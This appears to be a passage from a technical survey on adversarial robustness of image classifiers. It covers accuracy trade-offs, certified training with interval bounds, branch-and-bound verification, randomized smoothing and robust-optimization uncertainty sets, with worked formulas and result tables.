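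At a fixed radius, four times as many pixels require twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm's expected robust accuracy is barely above the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. They also found that the extra data is unnecessary in a second model, which has binary features, if the classifier first rounds each feature to one of its two values. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robust training reduces accuracy so little there.

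With enough data, a classifier in the model of Schmidt and colleagues can be both accurate and robust. Their theorem concerns robust accuracy, so it doesn't explain why clean accuracy should fall. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives an example where clean accuracy does fall, in which the correct output is the first of three input values. Training only on the input (0, 0, 1) provides no information about the first two weights and, because it favors small weights, sets both to 0. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with output 1 requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution makes each 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0. If the second input value has more than three times the variance of the first, the average error on ordinary inputs rises, even though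 the added example was correct.

More examples would make the estimates of both weights more precise. Consistent with this, the paper reports that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend, with adversarial training sometimes raising clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and lowering it when there were more. The loss may well grow at first and then shrink as data is added, but the datasets are finite, so what would happen with unlimited data is a conjecture.

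Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra images, and a second model learns to give the same answers under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that this method removes the accuracy loss entirely in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training made models more accurate and more robust than adversarial training did. Wang and colleagues prove that in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning.

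Part of the measured loss is avoidable. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES on the house-number images. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Clean accuracy was still 2.6 percentage points below the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of data matters a lot.

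### What counts as a mistake

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the loss to the training objective. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version, judged on its own, has a 60% chance. The usual objective compares the model's answer for the altered image with the correct probability for the original, so it penalises a model that correctly lowers its estimate to 60%. Their alternative, SCORE, compares it with the correct probability for the altered image:

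$$\text{usual: }\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\qquad\text{SCORE: }\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

Here p is the true probability of each label, p_θ is the model's estimate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that reproduces the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, but in most cases it does not minimize the usual objective.

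In practice nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images. Pang and colleagues therefore prove that, with a suitable measure of distance, SCORE differs from the usual loss by at most a constant C. This constant is the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the set. In a small experiment where C was about 0.12, pushing the usual loss below that value made SCORE worse, because the model's probabilities had become smoother than the true ones. Models trained with objectives based on this analysis ranked near the top of RobustBench at the time.

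If the true probabilities are constant within the set, C is zero and the two objectives agree, so this account can explain a loss of accuracy only where those probabilities vary. Also, a low SCORE doesn't guarantee that a classifier will give an attacked input its original label. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input looks like a member of the other class, so the most accurate classifier has a SCORE of zero but mislabels nearly every attacked input. That is inadequate for anyone who needs the original label, such as a bank processing cheques that a fraudster has altered.

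### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of varying quality, and in these runs the networks generally saw each image only once. To the results they fitted formulas that predict the loss, L, from the number of parameters, N, and of training images, D. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula is

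$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The last two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Worse synthetic images raise both E and B.

The formulas suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same compute, was about 1 point more robust. A larger run reached 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time, with 93.7% clean accuracy.

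E corresponds to an accuracy plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. These estimates extrapolate over many orders of magnitude and assume that training methods don't improve.

To find out why the plateau is below 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best model. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy across all 10,000 would be 90.5%. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label. The other 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the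 model, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from the average human error rate. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The same three people also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. With so few labellers, all from the research team, both figures are rough estimates, and their agreement with the predicted plateau could be a coincidence.

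Even so, the usual uncertainty set for CIFAR-10 evidently includes images it should not. If an alteration makes a horse look like a dog to people, the test still counts "horse" as the correct answer, so a model that agrees with people fails. Excluding these invalid images raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The model's remaining 1,902 failures are real mistakes, so invalid images explain only part of the shortfall.

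Invalid images may also reduce clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues saw preliminary signs that attacks during training create invalid images too, which would teach the model wrong labels. Wang and colleagues found that weaker attacks on borderline images raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, which would fit this explanation. The number of points of clean accuracy lost to invalid images is unknown.

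### Guarantees that require the wrong answer

A proof of robustness doesn't solve this problem, because it covers the invalid images as well. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their algorithm altered each digit, within a fixed radius, to resemble the closest image of a different digit, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At a radius of 0.4, which lets a black pixel become mid-grey, people changed their answer for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

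The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at that radius. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatic images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong.

A radius of 0.4 is unusually large, but even at 0.3, people changed their answer for 21% of the automatic images. The digits in the table above are 0.737 apart, so the separation argument implies that a perfect classifier exists at 0.3, but it would be wrong about every image that people now read as another digit. On the images whose label had changed, every network that Tramèr and colleagues trained against attacks agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. This was true even of networks trained at radii below 0.1.

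Robust ImageNet models also place the boundaries between categories differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used 1,008 images, each generated so that two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be near 50%, because a person's choice could match only one of the two disagreeing classifiers. The 17 other robust models are a fairer test, and they agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

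Changing the radius can't fully solve the problem. Some harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole image, alter many pixels by a large amount, while a few strokes can turn a 3 into a 5. If the radius is small enough to exclude every change that alters the correct label, the model remains exposed to larger harmless changes. If the radius is large enough to include those, the model must sometimes keep its old answer when the correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure of distance without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because labelling each input by its nearest example would then always give the right answer.

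## The further cost of a provable guarantee

Even when every image in the uncertainty set keeps its label, adversarial training shows only that known attacks fail. A provable guarantee requires giving up more performance, because verifiers can prove very little about a network trained only against attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with projected gradient descent at a radius of 8/255. The network withstood AutoAttack on 41.6% of test images, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image proved none of the first 500 safe.

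### Why the proof fails

The networks in this research consist mostly of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input keeps the same sign under every permitted alteration, the unit behaves like a linear function, which the verifier can handle easily. Units whose input is positive for some alterations and negative for others are harder to handle, because the verifier has to allow for both cases. Fifty such units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion.

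Adversarial training does not discourage these units, because its loss depends only on the one altered image that the attack returns. A network can therefore be robust and still be nearly impossible to analyse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers rewrite networks to compute the same function with more switching units. The rewritten networks are exactly as robust as the originals, but their robustness is harder to prove.

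### Interval bound propagation

Certified training makes networks easier to analyse by putting a simple verifier inside the training loop. The usual choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value. A pixel value x becomes the interval from x − ε to x + ε. Each layer then turns the intervals it receives, from l to u, into new ones:

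$$l' = W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b \qquad\qquad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b$$

W⁺ contains the layer's positive weights, W⁻ its negative weights, and b its constant terms. To find the lowest possible output, the method uses the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. The last layer's intervals give a lower bound on how far the correct answer's score exceeds each alternative's, and therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The calculation needs two numbers for each unit instead of one, so it takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

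The method is fast because it ignores how the units depend on one another. Suppose that two units both carry the value x and the output is their difference. The true output is x − x = 0, whatever the attacker does. But each unit has the interval from x − ε to x + ε, and the method combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other:

$$\big[(x-\varepsilon)-(x+\varepsilon),\;(x+\varepsilon)-(x-\varepsilon)\big]=[-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon]$$

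If an input x can change by up to ε = 0.1 in either direction and the correct answer's lead is 0.15 + (x − x), the true lead is always 0.15. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as if they varied independently, so it computes a lower bound of 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the proof fails even though no attack can succeed. These errors grow as the intervals pass through more layers.

Training on the upper bound reduces the errors by changing the network. If training halves the weights on the two units, the interval shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower bound rises to 0.05, and the proof succeeds. The change is harmless in this example because the difference was always zero. In a real network, the same training also shrinks weights that carry useful information, which is probably a large part of why clean accuracy falls. Melis and colleagues describe the early methods that trained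 only on such bounds as over-regularised, meaning they constrained the network more than was useful.

More precise bounds do not always produce better networks. De Palma reports that in earlier work the loosest bounds produced the best networks, apparently because they make the loss change more smoothly with the parameters. Kaulen and colleagues found this only partly true when they compared ordinary IBP with CROWN-IBP, tuning both with the same care. CROWN-IBP computes the final bounds with CROWN, a more precise verifier that describes each unit by linear formulas in the input, so that x − x cancels to zero. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.8% clean and 59.9% certified accuracy, compared with 71.4% and 55.5% for IBP. At 8/255, it had no clear advantage.

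### Mixing the attack with the intervals

Newer methods train on something between the loss under an attack and the interval bound. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

CC-IBP instead averages the correct answer's lead on the attacked image and the interval lower bound on that lead, with weights 1 − α and α, and then applies the loss function to the result. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging image, then computes intervals over only a small box around that image, inside the original uncertainty set. In all three methods, adjusting one setting moves training gradually from pure adversarial training to pure IBP.

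The best α depends heavily on the radius. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used an α of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 1% can matter, because interval losses can be very large. With an attack loss of 0.5 and an interval loss of 40, a 1% weight would make the interval term almost half of the total MTL-IBP loss. Melis and colleagues varied the weight in a related method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering the weight raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

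A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so a low value at the end of training proves nothing about it. The guarantee has to come entirely from running a verifier on the trained network.

### Branch-and-bound verification

De Palma's verification first runs quick checks on each image, using IBP and CROWN to try to prove that it is safe and an attack to try to show that it isn't. Images that remain undecided go to branch-and-bound, a slower method.

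This method picks a switching unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and passes through unchanged, and one where the input is negative and the unit outputs zero. The unit is linear within each case, so the verifier can calculate tighter bounds. If the correct answer keeps its lead in both cases, the image is safe. If the bound is still negative in one of them, the verifier splits that case at another unit, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an alteration that makes the network misclassify the image, or run out of time.

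The extra computation of branch-and-bound helps mainly at small radii. The original SABR paper used it to reach 62.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the network with the same settings and got almost the same clean accuracy, but CROWN alone could certify only 46.3% of images. At 8/255, CROWN certified 34.5%, barely less than the 35.1% originally reported with branch-and-bound. Interval training at the larger radius constrains networks so much that CROWN alone can prove nearly everything that can be proved.

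### Separating the price of robustness from the price of proof

Unlike an ordinary network, a certified network resists attacks, and a verifier can prove that it does. De Palma's experiment helps separate the performance lost to each property. It compares an adversarially trained "teacher" with a certified "student" that has the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The student trains with CC-IBP and an additional term that keeps its internal features close to the teacher's. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

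| Images and radius | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images | Certified, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% | not measured |
| | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% | not measured |
| | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% | not measured |
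| | Student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% | not measured |
| | Student | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% | 14.0% |

Verifying the teachers takes so long that De Palma tried it on only the first 500 test images. On ImageNet64 those images are not typical, since the student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on them and 14.0% on the full set of 50,000.

On CIFAR-10, the provable guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points at the small radius and 23.0 points at the large one. The paper has no ordinarily trained network of the same design, so it can't show how much accuracy the teacher had already lost. For a rough comparison, the narrower CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 13.3 points when they trained it against attacks at 8/255. If the seven-layer network lost a similar amount, the guarantee lowered accuracy considerably more than training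 against attacks did at that radius.

The 23-point gap reflects differences in the training recipes as well as the requirement for a provable guarantee. De Palma chose each teacher for the quality of the student it produced, and trained it for fewer passes through the data with a different optimiser. Melis and colleagues used the same architecture and had two teachers, with clean accuracies of 73.6% and 79.0% at 8/255. Their certified student had 53.7%, about 20 or 25 points lower depending on the teacher.

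The student is also slightly less robust than the teacher under AutoAttack in every row. At 8/255, AutoAttack would have to miss successful attacks on about 6% of all test images for the teacher to be easier to fool than the student. That is possible but would be a large error. The tailored attack on the most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench, for example, lowered its accuracy by only 2.2 points. A developer who picks the student is therefore probably giving up some real robustness as well as clean accuracy, in exchange for certainty about 35.5% of the images. That can be sensible when nobody can rule out a much better attack or when a regulator requires proof, but it makes little sense for someone who only wants a model that is hard to fool.

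The loss of clean accuracy that comes with a provable guarantee has shrunk somewhat. Training a student model to copy a teacher's features raised the student's clean accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255, and by 2.2 points on ImageNet64, without lowering certified accuracy. The full benefit requires a robust teacher. With an ordinary teacher, the student's clean accuracy at 2/255 was almost unchanged, but its certified accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

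A different architecture can also change how much accuracy is lost to a provable guarantee. SortNet is built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An attack of size ε can then reduce the correct answer's lead by at most 2ε, so the proof only has to check that the lead is larger than that. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy. It certifies nearly as many images as the teacher gets right under attack, but its clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's. At 2/255, it does much worse than the student, with 67.7% clean and 56.9% certified accuracy.

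### Whole curves instead of single results

Every method described so far has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a paper that reports only one setting can make a method look better or worse depending on which one it picks. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's whole trade-off curve, the set of results that no other setting beats on both measures. For each method and task, they used an automatic search to try 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the strength of the attack.

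The table compares the originally published results with one point from each new curve. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
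| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |

The mixed losses improve on plain IBP at a radius of 2/255, where SABR's clean accuracy is still more than 10 points higher after both methods are retuned. At 8/255, most of the apparent progress came from tuning. MTL-IBP's published clean accuracy was 4.4 points higher than IBP's, but retuning reduces the gap to 2.7 points, and MTL-IBP now certifies slightly fewer images than IBP. All four methods contribute points to the best combined curve at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled and urge researchers to concentrate on them.

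The published figures are also too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep the results comparable, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set. The new curves were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the difference may come from holding back a fifth of the training images for validation, but tuning on the test images clearly makes results look better. De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images, so a provable guarantee probably reduces performance somewhat more than the teacher and student comparison suggests.

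### Waiting for the verifier

De Palma's certified student for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about four and a half hours to train, compared with 37 minutes for its teacher. Verifying the student on the 10,000 test images would take an estimated 30 hours. For ImageNet64, training took less than four days, and verification would take an estimated two weeks.

These totals include long waits for images that the verifier never resolves. Ladner and colleagues report results for six recent networks trained with MTL-IBP, each checked on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Unresolved images can also make it unclear which network is better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, with 6.6% of checks unresolved. A wider version had 85.4%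 clean and 60.3% certified accuracy, with 14.3% unresolved. The wider network might be robust on anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% of images, so its lower certified accuracy may reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's robustness.

Longer time limits add a lot of computation but yield few extra proofs. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 hours to 227, and the curves stayed the same. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of letting verifiers run longer for a few more proofs.

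Verification time also limits how people can use a guarantee. Certified accuracy describes a fixed set of test images, so someone who wants a proof for a new photograph has to run the verifier on it. De Palma acknowledges that branch-and-bound is too slow to do this in real time. A quick check with IBP or CROWN is feasible, but it proves fewer images safe, and the networks it works best on are less accurate.

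Network size is another constraint. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier. They have about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the verifiers had to check them at a radius of just 1/255. The competition does include one image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow the attacker to change only one pixel. Certifying text models brings further difficulties, since changing a word isn't a small numerical change.

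### Errors in the proofs

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from one tool that its developer described as an early version. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer and solved 3,164 tasks. Rounding adds some uncertainty, because many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic while computers run them with rounded numbers.

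An attacker can also exploit such errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier that relies on limits on how quickly a network's outputs can change. They took an MNIST network with no special protection and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This left the network's real sensitivity essentially unchanged, but a bug made the certifier calculate a far lower value. It then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and provably robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the images.

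They wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the certification, although some rounding problems remain elsewhere. It calculates the sensitivity limits more slowly than the original, but only has to do so once for each network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which returns the most common label among many noisy copies of an image, avoids most of these problems by not analysing the network's internal structure at all. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that it can turn any black-box classifier into a smoothed one, so the size of the network is no obstacle to the proof. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the radius as

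$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The share of noisy copies that receive the most common label is at least p₁, and the share that receive the runner-up is at most p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

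On a CIFAR image, this l2 radius covers any alteration that changes each pixel value by at most about 2.9/255. On a full-size ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers changes of only about 0.4/255 per value. Smoothing is therefore strongest against attacks that change the image by a small total amount, and much weaker against small changes to every pixel at once.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same shares, but it also hides detail, which lowers clean accuracy. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, because p₁ and p₂ are estimated from those copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and raises this limit by about half, to 1.91.

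Each new certificate requires that computation again. Adversarial training, by contrast, adds computation only during training, and the finished network runs at normal speed. A smoothed classifier that uses 100,000 copies needs 100,000 passes through the network to certify one image. A few hundred copies may be enough if the user wants only the label, without a radius.

Smoothing certifies many more images on full-size ImageNet than interval methods do on the reduced version, although the uncertainty sets are different. In the 2019 paper *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a smoothed network had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. An ordinary network of the same architecture has about 76% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, which required more noise, clean accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues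 raised certified accuracy at the 0.5 radius to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network, to remove the noise from each copy before a standard classifier labels it.

Recent work tries to reduce the number of passes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certificates almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it reports 76% to 81% certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 3, which limits the sum of all the changes, while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29%. But the new method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network around each image. Unless the approximation error has a proven limit, the result may not hold for the network itself, so the 81% and the 29% may not be the same kind of guarantee.

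## Uncertainty sets in robust optimization

In the image experiments, the accuracy lost to adversarial training depended heavily on the shape and size of the uncertainty set. Researchers in robust optimization have studied this dependence since the 1970s, mostly on linear problems, where a short formula gives the effect of each set. When there are many independent errors that can partly cancel, a set much smaller than one covering the worst case gives enough protection.

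### The protection term

A linear program chooses the values of some variables to make one weighted sum as large or as small as possible, while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Suppose the delivery firm has to decide which parcels to load onto a truck that can carry b kilograms. For parcel j, let x_j be 1 if it goes on the truck and 0 if it stays behind. With a_j as the parcel's true weight, the load must satisfy

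$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_nx_n\le b$$

The firm knows only the weight ā_j printed on the label, which may be wrong by up to d_j in either direction:

$$a_j=\bar a_j+d_j\zeta_j,\qquad -1\le\zeta_j\le 1$$

Here ζ_j is the label's error as a share of the largest possible error, so a value of 1 means that the parcel is as heavy as it could be. The uncertainty set Z contains the combinations of errors that the firm wants to withstand. Requiring the truck to stay within its limit for all of them gives the robust counterpart of the constraint:

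$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j\;+\;\max_{\zeta\in Z}\sum_j d_jx_j\zeta_j\;\le\; b$$

The first sum is the labeled weight of the load. The maximum is the protection term, the capacity the firm must keep free in case the labels are wrong. A larger set Z can only raise this term, which leaves less room for parcels. Robustness worsens the solution to this problem only through the protection term.

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, show that each constraint in a linear program can have its own robust counterpart, even if the errors in different constraints are linked. For example, suppose two depots together never face a demand of more than 100 units, but all of it may fall on either depot. Each depot then has to stock 100 units, and knowing the limit on total demand doesn't reduce the stock needed unless the firm can postpone some decisions until it has seen the demand.

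### Box, ellipsoid and budget

Let t_j = d_j|x_j| be the most that error j can add to the load. The three classic uncertainty sets combine these amounts differently.

The box contains every combination of errors between −1 and 1, including the one in which every parcel on the truck is as heavy as possible. The protection term is therefore the sum of the t_j. This approach dates to *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (Soyster, 1973).

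The ellipsoid excludes the corners of the box, where many errors are extreme at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed this version in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. In its simplest form, the set is a ball of radius Ω, which contains every combination of errors whose squares add up to at most Ω². At the worst point of the ball, the size of each error is proportional to t_j, and the protection term is Ω times the square root of the sum of the t_j².

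The budget set allows at most Γ of the coefficients to deviate fully. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, introduced it as a way to adjust the level of conservatism. Each error still lies between −1 and 1, but the sizes of all the errors may add up to no more than Γ. The worst case spends this budget on the largest terms:

$$\text{box: }\sum_j t_j\qquad\text{ellipsoid: }\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2}\qquad\text{budget: sum of the }\Gamma\text{ largest }t_j$$

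If Γ isn't a whole number, the budget also covers a fraction of the next-largest term. With three parcels whose labels may be wrong by 5, 3 and 1 kg, the firm has to keep 9 kg free for the box set, 8 kg for a budget of Γ = 2, and √35, or about 5.9 kg, for a ball of radius 1. Raising Γ from zero to the number of uncertain terms gradually moves the solution from the nominal one to Soyster's.

### Why the budget version stays linear

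The square root in the ellipsoid's protection term turns a linear program into a conic quadratic one. Solvers can handle conic quadratic programs efficiently, but these are more demanding than linear programs. The budget version avoids the square root, but which of its terms are largest depends on which parcels the firm loads. Writing a separate constraint for every choice of 34 parcels out of 200 would take more than 10³⁸ constraints.

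Linear programming duality, which pairs every maximisation problem with a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value, avoids this list. For a given load, the protection term is the answer to a small linear program in which u_j is the share of error j that occurs:

$$\max_u\sum_j t_ju_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le u_j\le1,\;\;\sum_j u_j\le\Gamma$$

Its dual is

$$\min_{z,p}\;\Gamma z+\sum_j p_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+p_j\ge t_j,\;\; z\ge0,\;\;p_j\ge0$$

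The number z acts as a price for each unit of the budget, and p_j is at least the amount by which t_j exceeds that price. Any permitted z and p give an upper bound on the protection term:

$$\sum_j t_ju_j\;\le\;\sum_j(z+p_j)u_j\;\le\;\Gamma z+\sum_j p_j$$

By duality, the lowest of these bounds is exact. With the three parcels above and a budget of 2, setting z to 3 requires p to be 2 for the first parcel and 0 for the others. The bound is then 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 kg, which equals the protection term.

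The dual is useful because a minimum is much easier to keep below a limit than a maximum. To show that a maximum stays below the limit, the solver would have to check every pattern of errors, whereas a single permitted choice of z and p is enough for a minimum. The solver can therefore choose z and p together with the load:

$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\Gamma z+\sum_jp_j\le b,\qquad z+p_j\ge d_jx_j,\qquad z,p_j\ge0$$

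For 200 parcels, this adds only 201 variables, and every constraint is still linear. If some variables can be negative, extra variables must represent their absolute values, which again requires only linear constraints. The problem remains an integer linear program, since the firm can't load part of a parcel, and ordinary software can solve it.

### Two hundred equal errors

Suppose the firm loads 200 parcels and each label may be wrong by up to 1 kg. Under the box, it must keep 200 kg free so that the truck can never be overloaded. If the firm accepts a 1% chance of overloading, it can keep much less free, provided the errors are independent and average zero.

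The ellipsoid's size follows from a standard bound on sums of independent errors. For a reserve of r kilograms and any positive number s,

$$P\Big(\sum_jt_j\zeta_j>r\Big)\;\le\;e^{-sr}\prod_j\mathbb E\big[e^{st_j\zeta_j}\big]\;\le\;\exp\Big(-sr+\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_jt_j^2\Big)$$

The product in the middle is valid only because the errors are independent. The last step uses the fact that each error lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of zero. The right side is smallest when s equals r divided by the sum of the t_j². With r set to the ellipsoid's protection term, the result is

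$$P(\text{overload})\le e^{-\Omega^2/2}$$

A limit of 1% requires Ω to be about 3.03. For 200 errors of 1 kg each, the reserve is 3.03 × √200, or about 42.9 kg.

Bertsimas and Sim prove a tighter bound for the budget set, under the additional assumption that each error is as likely to be positive as negative by any given amount. For n uncertain terms, it is approximately

$$P(\text{overload})\;\lesssim\;1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\Big)$$

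where Φ(v) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than v standard deviations above the mean. A limit of 1% requires Γ to be about 1 + 2.33√n, which is 33.9 for 200 parcels. The table applies the same calculations to other numbers of equal errors.

| Uncertain terms | Box | Ellipsoid, at most 1% | Budget, at most 1% | Budget as a share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 84% |
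| 100 | 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 135.7 | 105.0 | 5% |

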